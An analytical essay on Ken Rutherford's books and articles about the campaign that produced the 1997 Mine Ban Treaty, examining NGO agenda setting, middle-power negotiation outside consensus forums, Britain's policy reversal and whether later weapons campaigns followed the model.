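# Ken Rutherford's "Disarming States" and the landmine ban as a model for weapons campaigns

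## Ken Rutherford, the landmine treaty and the two books

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel landmines. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as relief agencies, human rights groups and survivors' networks, had campaigned for a ban since the early 1990s through a coalition, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and other middle powers (states with diplomatic influence but no great-power military role) backed the ban and led the negotiations. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign. The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

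Ken Rutherford, an American political scientist who lost both legs to a mine and took part in the campaign, has spent much of his career explaining how the landmine ban came about. He argues that NGOs first brought governments to see landmines as a humanitarian problem, and that middle powers then negotiated a ban outside the forums where a single state could have blocked it. He developed this explanation in articles published in 1999 and 2000, in *Reframing the Agenda* (2003), which he edited with Stefan Brem and Richard Matthew, and in *Disarming States* (2010), his history of the movement. He also offered the landmine ban as a model for other weapons. How far that model carries over is a current question, because a coalition of NGOs has sought a treaty since 2013 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

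### A scholar inside the campaign

In 1993 Rutherford was working in Somalia for the International Rescue Committee, a relief agency, making small loans to people recovering from war and drought. He was on his way to look at lime production sites with colleagues and local businessmen when his vehicle hit a mine (McAvoy, 2011, *Bringing stability post-conflict*). He radioed for an aircraft and gave his blood type. Surgeons in Nairobi amputated his right leg, and he lost the left in 1997. *Public-Private Partnerships Are Essential in Helping Landmine Survivors* (Rutherford, 2004) and a HistoryNet profile (Banks, 2019) date the explosion to 16 December 1993. Georgetown University's *‘Walk the Earth in Peace’* (2024) gives 13 December, which is probably an error.

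Five months after the explosion, on 13 May 1994, he testified at a United States Senate hearing on "The Global Landmine Crisis", called by Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, the leading opponent of mines in Congress. The State Department sent a witness, but the Defense Department declined to. In September 1995 Rutherford and another survivor, Jerry White, founded the Landmine Survivors Network at a United Nations conference in Vienna. Ahearn (1998), in *A Real Survivor*, traces the network to Rutherford's discovery there of how effective personal testimony could be. The network joined the ICBL and pressed for a duty to help victims. The finished treaty was the first disarmament treaty to ask states to assist with victims' care, rehabilitation and reintegration.

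Rutherford began a doctorate in government at Georgetown in the autumn of 1995 and finished it in 2000, so he was studying the campaign while he worked in it. He then taught in Missouri. In 2010 he moved to James Madison University in Virginia, where he directed a centre for post-conflict recovery and, according to the university's *Kenneth R. Rutherford*, is a professor of political science.

His position gave him evidence that an outsider would have struggled to get. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000), the main article on the campaign, draws on notes he took among the diplomats in Ottawa in December 1997 and on a letter to him from the Red Cross. He also interviewed South Africa's defence minister, Joe Modise, who told him that the views of Norman Schwarzkopf, the American general who had commanded the 1991 Gulf War, had weighed heavily in South Africa's decision to ban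 mines. Schwarzkopf had signed a newspaper letter that an American veterans' group paid for. Modise's account is better evidence of his government's reasons than a guess from the order of events, though he may have given the campaign too much credit because he was talking to a campaigner.

The same position can also bias his account. A campaigner attends the campaign's meetings and hears from the officials who came to support it, but he sees much less of what happened inside defence ministries, and he has reasons to think the campaign's work mattered. The article's treatment of Britain is an example. Rutherford gives NGOs, working through Diana, Princess of Wales, much of the credit for Britain's change of policy, and he lists her trip to Bosnia with the Landmine Survivors Network among the things that moved the public and Tony Blair's government. Rutherford hosted that trip himself in August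 1997, but Blair's government had already announced a ban in May, with a reservation for exceptional circumstances. The trip could at most have helped to remove that reservation. Her visit to Angola in January with the British Red Cross is far more likely to have influenced the change of policy.

In the same article, however, Rutherford concedes that many of the NGOs' statistics were inflated and that journalists and officials repeated them without checking. This was an awkward admission from a member of the coalition less than three years after its victory.

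### What an antipersonnel mine is

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off. King (2004), in *The Myths and Realities of Demining*, describes the two main types. A blast mine explodes under direct pressure, typically 20 to 50 pounds, and often has a plastic case with so little metal that detectors have trouble finding it. Most fragmentation mines work by tripwire. A pull of one or two pounds can be enough to set one off, and the fragments can kill at more than 100 yards. With both types, nobody chooses the target or the moment, and the soldier who laid the mine may have left years before it explodes.

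Professional armies traditionally used mines to guard positions or to steer an enemy into a field of fire, and most of the casualties were soldiers. According to Rutherford, from the Vietnam War onwards poorly trained forces laid large numbers of mines where civilians lived and seldom marked or mapped the minefields. Some forces chose these areas deliberately. Guerrillas in Afghanistan used mines to drive people off the land, and both Croat and Serb forces in Bosnia used them to keep refugees of other groups from returning home.

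Landmines keep doing harm after a war ends because they can stay active for up to 50 years, according to Praeger, the publisher of *Disarming States*. Farmers cannot work mined fields, so they overuse the land that is left. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* adds that leftover mines hinder the return of refugees, economic development and peacekeeping. Mine injuries are also expensive to treat. Red Cross hospitals needed 103 units of blood for every 100 mine injuries, compared with 45 for every 100 war wounded overall. A 1991 study found more than 30,000 amputees in Cambodia, out of a population of 8.5 million, and another 5,000 in camps on the Thai border.

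Worldwide totals are much less certain. The usual figure in the 1990s was 26,000 people killed or injured each year, most of them civilians. Rutherford's 2004 article reports a fall to about 11,700 in 2002. Part of that fall may reflect a high starting estimate, given what he had conceded about the campaign's numbers.

### The rules before the ban

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already dealt with mines. It is a framework with separate protocols, each restricting one kind of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and, later, blinding lasers. According to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-1*, states negotiated the convention in Geneva from 1978 to 1980, and it came into force in 1983.

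Rutherford calls the 1980 protocol's original restrictions on mines minimal. They regulated how armies used mines but did not ban them. When member states met in the mid-1990s to strengthen the protocol, they discussed its scope, how long unmarked mines could stay active, mines that defeat detectors, and limits on transfers, which suggests how much the original text had left open. After fifteen years, only 52 states had ratified it. The United States signed the treaty in 1982, but it did not reach the Senate for approval until May 1994, the month Rutherford testified.

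Tightening the CCW into a ban was not realistic, because its members decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision by objecting. Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, quotes the Law of the Sea Convention's definition of consensus, "the absence of any formal objection". This differs from a unanimous vote because usually nobody votes at all, and a state that dislikes a proposal may let it through by keeping quiet. But a state that cares enough to object will win, so outcomes tend towards whatever the least willing member can accept. Russia, India, China and the United States all held that they still needed mines, so the CCW talks dealt only with restrictions.

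The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing body for arms control negotiations, has the same rule, and even a state that supports a proposal can block it there. In 1997 Mexico, which favoured a landmine ban, led a group of states that kept landmines off the Conference's agenda. Mexico wanted the Conference to take up nuclear disarmament first, and it feared that a landmine treaty would take longer there than in the separate talks that Canada had started.

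### From the first campaign to the treaty

Those separate talks, the Ottawa Process, ran from October 1996 to December 1997 outside the standing UN forums. The main dates, most of them from Rutherford's articles, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Medico International, a German medical NGO, decide to form an international campaign |
| October 1992 | Six NGOs launch the ICBL with a joint call for a ban |
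| March 1995 | Belgium becomes the first state to ban antipersonnel mines by national law |
| May 1996 | CCW members adopt an amended mine protocol, stricter than the old one but short of a ban |
| October 1996 | Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, calls on states to sign a comprehensive ban |
| September 1997 | Negotiators meet in Oslo for the final drafting |
| December 1997 | 122 states sign the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa |
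| 1 March 1999 | The treaty enters into force |

Fourteen months passed between Axworthy's call and the signing. Rutherford contrasts this with the decades that arms control negotiations often take, and writes that no other major treaty had come into force so quickly. Official opinion changed just as abruptly. By his account, every state still regarded landmines as legal weapons in 1994.

The May 1996 protocol is the entry that matters most for Rutherford's argument. It was the best that the consensus rule would allow after a full review, when public pressure for a ban was already strong. The states that wanted more then began to organise outside the CCW. A critic of the campaign could answer that the great powers had helped write the protocol, an advantage the later treaty lacked.

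### "Disarming States"

Praeger published *Disarming States* in December 2010. The publisher presents it as a detailed history of the campaign and describes the ban as the first time citizens' groups around the world had stopped the use of a whole class of weapon. This overstates the result, because Russia stayed outside the treaty, and Rutherford recorded in 2000 that Russian forces had been using mines in Chechnya, Dagestan and Georgia. The movement won a legal ban among the states that joined and some policy changes, such as export limits, among those that did not.

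*Disarming States* begins with the NGOs that brought landmines to international attention by forming the ICBL. It then covers the mid-size states they recruited (the publisher gives Austria, Canada and Switzerland as examples) and ends with how NGOs influence the international agenda, especially when they seek legal bans on weapons. Rutherford did research and interviews in ten countries for the book, which also has an extensive bibliography on landmines. Williams and Leahy both endorsed it. They knew the events as well as anyone, but they are also among the book's protagonists, so their endorsements are weak evidence that the account is balanced.

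The book builds on three earlier articles. The 1999 article, on negotiation, compares the Ottawa Process with the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where states banned expanding bullets and chemical gases by majority vote. The *World Politics* article of October 2000 is about agenda setting, which means getting governments and the public to treat something as an important problem and to see it in a particular way. The book takes its title from the third, *A theoretical examination of disarming states* (Rutherford, 2000), which considers the ban in light of three theories of international relations. Neorealists explain what states do by their security and relative power. Neoliberals add that self-interested states will cooperate where institutions make cooperation worthwhile. Constructivists hold that states' interests are partly a product of shared ideas and norms, which other actors can change.

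Rutherford accepts that the first two theories can explain why states signed the treaty. But he argues that they cannot explain where the idea of a ban came from, since every state opposed one in 1991. He uses constructivism to explain this, because it allows that NGOs and individuals can create a norm and persuade governments to accept it.

This makes his thesis narrower than the book's publicity suggests. It mainly explains why governments were discussing a ban at all. A state could have joined that discussion because of the NGOs and then signed the treaty because it had no use for mines. Rutherford acknowledges this gap near the end of the *World Politics* article, where he describes any argument that states signed because of the NGOs' agenda setting as "hypothetical".

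### "Reframing the Agenda"

The earlier book puts the landmine case beside others. Rutherford and colleagues claim that NGOs and middle powers, working together, can generally change international security policy without a superpower leading. Seven case studies follow Matthew's introduction. Rutherford writes on landmines, Brem on small arms, Rachel Stohl on child soldiers and Virgil Wiebe on cluster bombs. The other three concern nuclear weapons. Alyn Ware examines the 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, Meray Datan examines nuclear norms, and Morten Bremer Moerli examines a proposed treaty to cut off the production of fissile material. Matthew and Brem each add a concluding chapter. A year later, Rutherford co-edited *Landmines and Human Security* with Matthew and McDonald. That book is solely about landmines and brings together activists, scholars, officials and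 survivors.

The comparison is the more valuable part of the 2003 volume for anyone who wants to use the landmine ban as a model, because the causes of a success cannot be separated from its coincidental features by studying that success alone. If NGOs and friendly middle powers also worked together on small arms or nuclear weapons and achieved less, then their partnership was not sufficient, and something about landmines or that particular campaign must have made the difference.

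According to the publisher's summary, the contributors show "conclusively" that such coalitions work, but their chapter titles are more cautious. Brem's title on small arms begins "Too Much Too Soon?", Wiebe's mentions both cooperation and conflict between NGOs and middle powers, and Matthew uses the title of the conclusion to ask whether these coalitions are "A Significant Force in World Politics?" Shannon (2005) discussed the volume over three pages in *Framing and Shaming*, published in *International Studies Review*, the field's main review journal. Both terms in that title fit the landmine campaign well, since its members presented mines as a humanitarian matter and embarrassed governments that held out. When the book appeared, it was still unclear whether the same methods would work elsewhere. By 2003 only the landmine coalition had obtained a treaty banning a weapon outright, so the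 general claim that such coalitions work depended heavily on Rutherford's own chapter.

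## How campaigners made landmines a humanitarian issue

In his October 2000 article in *World Politics*, Rutherford explains how an obscure weapon became a diplomatic priority. He borrows concepts from communication scholars, who had studied how news coverage affects which problems American voters think about. In applying these concepts to international politics, he treats NGOs as the source of the message and journalists as its main carriers.

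His model has two levels. The first is cognitive agenda setting, in which campaigners get governments and the public to think of landmines as an important problem. The second is norm agenda setting, in which campaigners change how governments judge the weapon and what governments think they should do about it. If a minister agrees that mines are a serious problem but wants only better maps and more clearance, the campaign has succeeded only at the cognitive level.

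Each level has three components. Framing means selecting some elements of an issue to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. A schema is the way people organise their thinking, which reduces complicated information to a few manageable forms. Priming activates a schema, mainly through frequent and intense media exposure. Rutherford fills in the six combinations as follows:

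| | Cognitive agenda setting | Norm agenda setting |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Landmines as a new, humanitarian issue | Horrible effects, out of proportion to military use |
| Schema | Shocking statistics | Contests over who would lead |
| Priming | Victims' stories | Incoherent arguments from states opposed to a ban |

### Getting attention

Landmines were an old weapon, but the issue was new to most policymakers. Most of the writing on the legality of mines dates from after the ICBL's launch in 1992. Rutherford traces the change in the United States to January 1991, when the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children told the Senate about mine survivors in camps on the Cambodian border and called for a ban. He believes this was the first time anyone had publicly treated mines there as a humanitarian concern rather than a security one.

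Treating landmines as a humanitarian issue gave refugee agencies, churches and human rights groups an obvious claim to join a discussion that defence ministries and arms control specialists would dominate if it were about security. The campaign was also lucky in its timing. Mark Gwozdecky, a Canadian official central to the treaty talks, said the arms control agenda was bare, so negotiators had little to distract them from the NGOs' demand.

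Statistics then made the problem easier to grasp. Campaigners said there might be 200 million mines in at least 64 countries, that 80% of the victims were civilians, and that mines had killed and maimed more people than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons combined. Patrick Blagden, a United Nations demining expert, estimated that the world needed fifty times its existing clearance capacity just to stabilise the situation. This would have meant training at least 170,000 more deminers, and accidents would probably have killed or injured about 2,000 of them a year. These figures suggested that clearance alone could not solve the problem while armies kept laying mines.

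Survivors' stories made the numbers easier to understand. The ICBL and the Red Cross featured survivors in their literature and sponsored them to attend conferences, and Canada and its allies described them in speeches. Rutherford calls this perhaps the most significant reason the movement gained attention so quickly. He contrasts it with the campaign against nuclear weapons, which relied mainly on legal and medical experts, and suggests that a lack of victims may explain that campaign's weaker results. This explanation is doubtful, because survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have campaigned since the 1950s. His other suggestion, that states have far more at stake in giving up nuclear weapons, is more convincing.

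Survivors could also be prominent in the campaign while diplomats paid little attention to their needs. When Rutherford met Diana at Sarajevo airport in August 1997, he complained that international discussion of a ban had tended to ignore victims' problems, and that victims became forgotten in their own homes (The Independent, *Victim's praise for Diana's message on landmines*, 1997). The treaty's provision on victim assistance was partly a response to this neglect.

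### The inflated figures

Rutherford gives examples of how inflated the statistics were. The first estimate of the mines Iraqi forces laid in the Gulf War was 9 million, but a survey a few years later found about 1.7 million. The first estimate for Afghanistan was 35 million, later cut to 10 million. Even the lower figure would have required Soviet forces to lay 3,000 mines a day for nine years. A Red Cross deminer said the Angolan estimate implied four jumbo jets full of mines arriving every day for 20 years.

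Some of these errors came from outside the NGOs. The figure of 200 million mines worldwide came from Blagden, and the US State Department estimated 80 to 110 million in 1994 before lowering this to 59 to 69 million in 1998. But the campaign did spread the high figures. In June 1997 Diana told a London seminar, which Rutherford's own Landmine Survivors Network had helped to organise, that there were said to be around 110 million mines in the world, and that Angola had 15 million for a population of 10 million (Spencer 1997, *Responding to Landmines*).

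According to Rutherford, serious questions about the numbers came mainly in the last months before the signing, too late to draw attention away from the issue. The exaggeration therefore did the campaign little harm at the time. It also mostly didn't weaken the central argument, because the worst errors were in estimates of how many mines were in the ground, while the case for a ban depended on the harm mines did to civilians. Hospital records and counts of amputees were better evidence of that harm. The errors matter more for estimating how large and expensive clearance would be, since Blagden's calculation makes sense only if the number of mines is roughly right.

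A campaign risks more credibility when its opponents check its figures early, or when it needs governments to trust its reports after the treaty is signed. The ICBL did correct some of its figures. Rutherford takes the lower Gulf War figure from the campaign's own 1999 monitoring report, and by then the ICBL had dropped its claim that armies were laying more than 40,000 mines a week. But memorable numbers are hard to withdraw, and CNN still broadcast the claim in September 1999.

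### Changing how governments judged mines

Campaigners' main normative argument concerned proportionality, the rule in the 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions that armed forces must weigh the military advantage of an attack against the harm to civilians. They argued that the civilian harm from landmines as a whole outweighed the military gain. They also argued that a commander cannot make this judgment at all, because nobody knows who will be near a mine when it explodes years later.

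The argument about the commander is closer to the law, which applies to particular attacks. Adding up the effects of every mine applies the rule to a whole type of weapon, and a government could reasonably object that its own marked and fenced minefields should not be treated the same as a guerrilla army's. But the total was much easier for a public campaign to explain.

Campaigners also argued that mines were illegal because they were indiscriminate. Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that shells and bombs can't distinguish a child from a soldier either. But he conceded that mines last longer and so cause many civilian casualties after a war.

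Under the proportionality argument, campaigners could admit that mines had some military use and needed to show only that it was limited. In March 1996 the Red Cross published a study that reached this conclusion, with endorsements from leaders in nine countries. The open letter signed by General Schwarzkopf followed in April. When the ICBL's American branch announced in 1999 that mines had no military value, Rutherford called this a misstatement because it moved the debate back to military questions the campaign had tried to avoid.

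The contest over leadership gave journalists a story to follow. The ICBL drew up a list of "good guys" at the CCW conferences and circulated it to the media, putting pressure on the governments left off it. Rutherford also describes how NGOs worked through well-known individuals. In Canada, they publicly supported foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy for taking the lead, and the government invited some NGOs to join its CCW delegations in 1995 and 1996. In South Africa, a coalition of more than 100 NGOs had ties to Nelson Mandela and his ministers that dated from the struggle against apartheid. The government banned mines in February 1997.

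The American case is the most awkward for the model, because the United States had an early lead, active NGOs and a committed senator but did not sign the treaty. Senator Leahy took up the issue after meeting children in Central America who had been disabled by mines. He worked closely with the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, and in 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend his ban on exports. In 1994 President Clinton became the first leader to call for a ban at the United Nations.

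The last of the six combinations, incoherent arguments from opponents, is more a result of the others than a campaign method. Governments that wanted to keep mines expressed sympathy for the victims and then defended the weapon on military grounds. Rutherford calls this incoherent, which is too strong. A government can accept that a weapon does harm and still think the military need is greater, and the proportionality rule requires this comparison. But the position was hard to defend in public, because generals had to explain border defence to people who had seen photographs of amputees.

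Public opinion also favoured the campaign. Rutherford cites a 1996 Gallup survey in 21 countries that asked whether people wanted their own country to sign a treaty banning landmines. Support ranged from 58% in Japan to 92% in Denmark, with 60% in the United States, 82% in India and 83% in Russia. Few politicians wanted to oppose a ban openly because majorities supported it. But the level of support was a poor guide to which states joined, since Japan signed and Russia and India did not.

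### Britain's reversal

Rutherford describes Britain as one of the treaty's strongest opponents until mid-1997. He writes that the issue first attracted attention there in January 1997, when Diana visited Angola with the British Red Cross and the Halo Trust, a mine clearance charity, and called for a ban. Newspapers quoted an unnamed minister who called her a "loose cannon". Many suspected Earl Howe, a junior defence minister, but he said he did not recognise the remarks, according to The Irish Times' *Tory calls princess a loose cannon*. Several months after the trip, Rutherford writes, the minister David Davis announced that Britain would support a ban. Blair's Labour government introduced its own ban in May, with an exception that it soon dropped.

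The parliamentary record does not support this order of events. Hansard (1996), the official report of debates, shows that Davis announced support for a total worldwide ban on 22 April 1996, nine months before the Angola trip. He also promised to destroy almost half of Britain's stockpile and stop all exports. Until such a ban was agreed, however, the government would replace its old mines with self-destructing ones, and ministers could still authorise the old type in exceptional circumstances. Davis restated this policy in the Commons in February 1997, a month after Diana's visit. He quoted the head of the British Red Cross, who had said during the trip that the charity was delighted with the 1996 measures (Hansard, 1997).

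NGOs had been lobbying MPs for some time before that. The House of Commons motion *Banning The Export Of Anti-Personnel Mines* welcomed a campaign by the aid agency CAFOD and called for an immediate halt to exports. It was signed by 236 MPs, three of whom later withdrew their signatures. In November 1995, *Anti-Personnel Mines* (Michie, 1995) called for a worldwide ban on use, production and trade, and 131 MPs signed it.

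The 1997 election changed British policy. Davis had preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Labour also joined the Ottawa Process. On 21 May the new foreign secretary, Robin Cook, banned the manufacture and trade of mines without waiting for other countries, and promised to phase out British stocks by 2005. He also suspended their use. According to Hansard's *Land mines*, the government could lift the suspension if a specific operation would otherwise put British forces at risk, but it would have to report the decision to Parliament.

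Cook's explanation is some of the best evidence for the norm level of Rutherford's model. In Disarmament Diplomacy's *New UK Landmines Policy* (1997), he says that landmines "have limited military use, but create unlimited civilian casualties", which is almost word for word the campaigners' proportionality argument. But the decision also fulfilled an election promise, and Labour had taken its position before Diana got involved. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian noted in its report on her Angola trip that her critics accused her of backing Labour's existing policy.

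The exception lasted longer than Rutherford's account suggests. The government removed it on 31 July 1998, almost a year after the Bosnia trip (Hansard, 1998). Britain had by then signed a treaty that allowed no exceptions, and it ratified the treaty the day it removed the exception. The Irish Times' *Total landmine ban comes into force as Diana tribute* reported that the government had wanted the ban in place by the first anniversary of Diana's death. She probably influenced the date, but the treaty already required the change.

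Diana's main contribution was publicity. One MP told the Commons in February 1997 that 90% of people in a poll agreed with her about a worldwide ban. That level of support would have made it harder for Labour to abandon its promise, although there is no sign it wanted to. The corrected dates weaken Rutherford's claims about Diana, but they fit his broader claim about NGOs fairly well, because pressure from CAFOD and sympathetic MPs came before the first change in policy.

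### Why the issue arose when it did

Rutherford considers three other explanations for the timing. One is that armed groups had begun to use mines widely and that the US military wanted to keep mines away from terrorists. He replies that heavy mining in the 1980s did not lead to international action. Soviet forces laid mines irresponsibly in Afghanistan that decade, in greater numbers than all professional armies did in the 1990s, and Cambodia was also heavily mined.

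Soldiers had laid most of the mines in the ground by hand, and Rutherford says that mines dropped from the air caused few of the casualties. This is a good argument against another explanation of the crisis, that new technology created it. The newer systems did make accurate maps impossible. A British one called Ranger could fire 1,296 mines in a minute, and an Italian one let a helicopter drop 2,496.

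The end of the Cold War is harder to dismiss. It let governments pay attention to less strategic weapons, and it let NGOs work in mined areas that had been too dangerous or politically closed to them. Rutherford objects that it cannot explain why landmines rose up the agenda while child soldiers and environmental damage remained low priorities. That means it was not sufficient, but it may still have been necessary. His own examples suggest this, since the mines in Afghanistan and Cambodia attracted little attention during the Cold War and a great deal soon after it. Most plausibly, the end of the Cold War gave NGOs the opportunity to get landmines onto the agenda, and they used it.

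Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns on several weapons and also found a mix of key factors: uncertainty about policy, the chance to reframe an issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships. Rutherford's model covers reframing at length but resources only briefly. Yet Rutherford (1999) reports in a workshop draft, *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*, that Bobby Mueller, a co-founder of the ICBL, mocked the idea that e-mail had won the ban and credited political strength and money.

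Two years before Rutherford's article, Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, had also explained the ban through the work of NGOs. Price treats landmines as a hard case because scholars had mostly studied the influence of such groups outside security policy. He argues that campaigners taught states what their security interests were. Rutherford adopts Price's idea of grafting, or attaching a new norm to one that governments already accept, such as human rights. The two accounts treat norms similarly, but Price makes the bolder claim, because a government can put landmines on its agenda without changing its view of its interests.

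Press coverage and official speeches are good evidence that an issue has reached the agenda, but much weaker evidence of why a government signed. A minister may repeat a campaign's arguments to defend a decision made for other reasons. It therefore matters that Rutherford calls the step from agenda setting to signature "hypothetical". To test that step, he would need to know how cabinets and defence ministries reached their decisions. His interview with South Africa's defence minister offers some such evidence, but for Britain he relies mostly on the order of public events, and he gets part of that order wrong.

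## How middle powers negotiated the ban without the great powers

By early 1996 the campaign had persuaded a group of governments to want a ban, but the CCW talks in Geneva could produce only restrictions. During those talks, 14 of the governments began meeting to compare positions and discuss how to reach a ban. In his 1999 article on the Hague and Ottawa conventions, Rutherford explains how they did it. He lists eight features that the Ottawa Process shared with the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and contrasts them with the usual way of negotiating arms control:

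| Feature | Ottawa Process | Usual practice, according to Rutherford |
|---|---|---|
| A national leader's invitation | Axworthy calls for a treaty | An international organisation starts the talks |
| Majority voting | Delegates could vote, but never did | Consensus |
| Almost no verification | A minimal procedure for questioning compliance | Formal verification |
| A wider peace aim | Less suffering and a more peaceful world | States' own security |
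| Speed | 14 months | Years or decades |
| Great-power opposition | The United States, Russia and China stay out | Great powers support the treaty |
| NGO involvement | NGOs take part in the talks | Only states take part |
| A simple prohibition | No antipersonnel mines, no exceptions | Complicated rules that states can interpret as they like |

Rutherford calls these eight features negotiating strategies, but nobody chose great-power opposition, and the wider aim of peace is more a motive than a method. The Hague comparison is also weaker than he suggests. Tsar Nicholas II, who called the 1899 conference, ruled a great power, and only Britain and the United States opposed any of the three declarations banning weapons. States don't need most of the eight features to conclude a weapons treaty, since the other agreements in Rutherford's comparison, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, came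 about without them. The list is most useful as an account of how governments can conclude a treaty when great powers object.

### The deadline and the unused vote

Axworthy made his call at the end of a conference in Ottawa that 50 states attended, with 24 observers, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). He asked governments to come back in December 1997 and sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Rutherford counts 425 days between the call and the signing, and some diplomats thought the plan "foolhardy".

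The deadline forced governments that had endorsed a ban in principle to choose between signing and backing out in public. The United States, for example, had called in 1994 for the "eventual elimination" of mines without saying when. The head of the Italian campaign said the deadline helped get Italy, one of the world's leading producers, to join instead of deliberating further. As more governments committed, staying out became more embarrassing for the rest.

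Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty. Governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, and 97 of them declared in Brussels in June that they would negotiate a total ban in Oslo. The declaration set the purpose of the Oslo conference before it opened.

Rutherford compares the speed of these talks with earlier negotiations, but two of his figures are wrong. He gives 38 months for the Chemical Weapons Convention, although his own dates, December 1969 and January 1993, are about 277 months apart. He also says states signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1970, after 21 months, but it opened for signature in April 1972, 33 months after his starting date. The corrections make the Ottawa Process look even faster by comparison. But the chemical weapons negotiators also had to design an international inspection system, which the landmine negotiators chose not to do.

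The rules in Oslo allowed delegates to decide by a two-thirds majority. A government that wanted an exception had to find allies first, whereas in the CCW it could get one by holding out alone. Rutherford argues that this discouraged proposals to weaken the ban, because a delegation needed to know that many others supported it before making one. The rule could have this effect even if nobody called a vote.

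The United States was the main test. By Rutherford's account, it did not take the talks seriously until the treaty was nearly complete, and a senior congressional aide called its position "arrogant and kind of naive". Its delegation came to Oslo with five demands: an exception for Korea, a later date of entry into force, a changed definition of an antipersonnel mine, stricter verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. It presented them as a single package, which made bargaining harder because a government that favored stricter verification would also have had to accept mines in Korea.

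The other delegations refused, mainly because they wanted a ban without exceptions. Senator Leahy supported them against his own government, arguing that a treaty that works by stigmatising a weapon cannot set different standards for different countries. The American delegation had no veto, so it could only sign or stay out.

Rutherford is right to be cautious in saying that majority voting "may have prevented" the United States from derailing the ban. Many of the same governments had discussed landmines in Geneva a year earlier, where decisions required consensus, and agreed only to restrictions, which suggests that the voting rule mattered. But most of the governments negotiating in Oslo had already committed to a ban, so they might have agreed to one by consensus too, if the United States had stayed away.

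### What states and NGOs each supplied

Governments supplied the invitation, the venues, much of the money and the legal power to adopt a treaty. The ICBL gave them information, organised meetings and helped to draft recommendations for the leading pro-ban states. It also took part in several of the drafting conferences and put pressure on governments at home. Steffen Kongstad, a Norwegian diplomat, said that consensus rules isolate NGOs from negotiations. Rutherford suggests that NGOs were so active in the Ottawa Process because it had no such rules, so they could argue for a full ban without fearing that states would give it up to reach consensus.

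He also acknowledges that open talks have drawbacks. A negotiator who compromises in public risks criticism from nationalists at home, and governments find it harder to settle a dispute with a quiet deal on an unrelated matter.

The partnership was much closer in some regions than in others. In a focus group held at the signing, 88% of Western government representatives said NGOs had a positive influence on their country's support for the ban, but only 21% of African representatives did. By March 1999, 40 of the 48 African states in Rutherford's figures had signed. Much of the treaty's support therefore came from governments whose officials mostly did not credit NGOs for it. Rutherford's explanation fits Canada and South Africa better than it fits Africa as a whole, where the example of other African governments may have mattered more.

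### Giving up verification

The treaty has a procedure for questioning a state's compliance, but Rutherford describes it as minimal, long and torturous. The treaty's supporters left out anything stronger because they wanted as many signatures as possible to offset the great powers' opposition, and intrusive inspections might have deterred governments from signing. Some also doubted that inspectors working for states could do much in the remote places where many mine accidents happen.

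One objection to such a ban is that a government can sign it and then cheat. The historian Geoffrey Best called legal bans without verification "mere ploughings of the sand". Rutherford replies that hidden landmines do not threaten another country's survival, whereas a hidden nuclear weapon might. This is a good answer for landmines, but it limits the model to weapons that a government would gain little by keeping in secret.

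Five members of the ICBL, including Human Rights Watch, set up the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report on what each government does about mines. Its researchers came from a network of 1,300 NGOs in more than 80 countries. Rutherford calls it the first systematic effort by NGOs to monitor compliance with an arms control treaty. This monitoring is a partial substitute for inspections, because NGOs can publicly embarrass a government but cannot demand entry to a military depot.

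A fair test of such monitors' independence is whether they will criticise a government they sympathise with. In 2026 they reported that Ukraine, a treaty member defending itself against invasion, had been using antipersonnel mines (ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)), but they had no means of making it stop.

### Did later campaigns follow the model?

Rutherford expected campaigners against the use of child soldiers to have to leave their consensus forum. He repeated this forecast in his October 2000 *World Politics* article, although he also reported there that governments had reached agreement in that forum in January. The UN General Assembly had adopted the resulting protocol in May. It bars states from conscripting anyone under 18 and requires them to take all feasible measures to keep soldiers under 18 out of direct combat. It still lets armies accept younger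 volunteers, as the United States wanted, and the United States ratified it in 2002. The forecast was wrong, and the outcome was nearly the reverse of the landmine treaty, since the protocol set a weaker rule and the leading objector accepted it.

Rutherford was closer to right about small arms, where he thought NGOs might also have to take the talks out of a consensus forum. Governments negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons including small arms, under a consensus rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the following week by 154 votes to 3. Consensus failed as Rutherford expected, but the supporters didn't need a separate process like Ottawa's because the General Assembly can vote. They also settled for regulation rather than a ban. Rutherford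 had foreseen that going further would be difficult, since civilians legally own small arms in many countries and the weapons have legitimate uses.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is the closest repeat of the landmine negotiations. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later, much as mines do. The mine clearance charity MAG (2026) says the landmine treaty inspired the convention. When the CCW could not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway started separate talks in February 2007 with sympathetic governments and NGOs. They finished the text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out. The negotiators compromised more than they had in Oslo by letting members take part in military operations with allies that still use cluster munitions.

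In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. They had negotiated it at the UN under rules that allowed voting. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Middle powers can evidently repeat the procedure, even for the most important weapons, but the resulting treaty may not bind any state that has the weapon.

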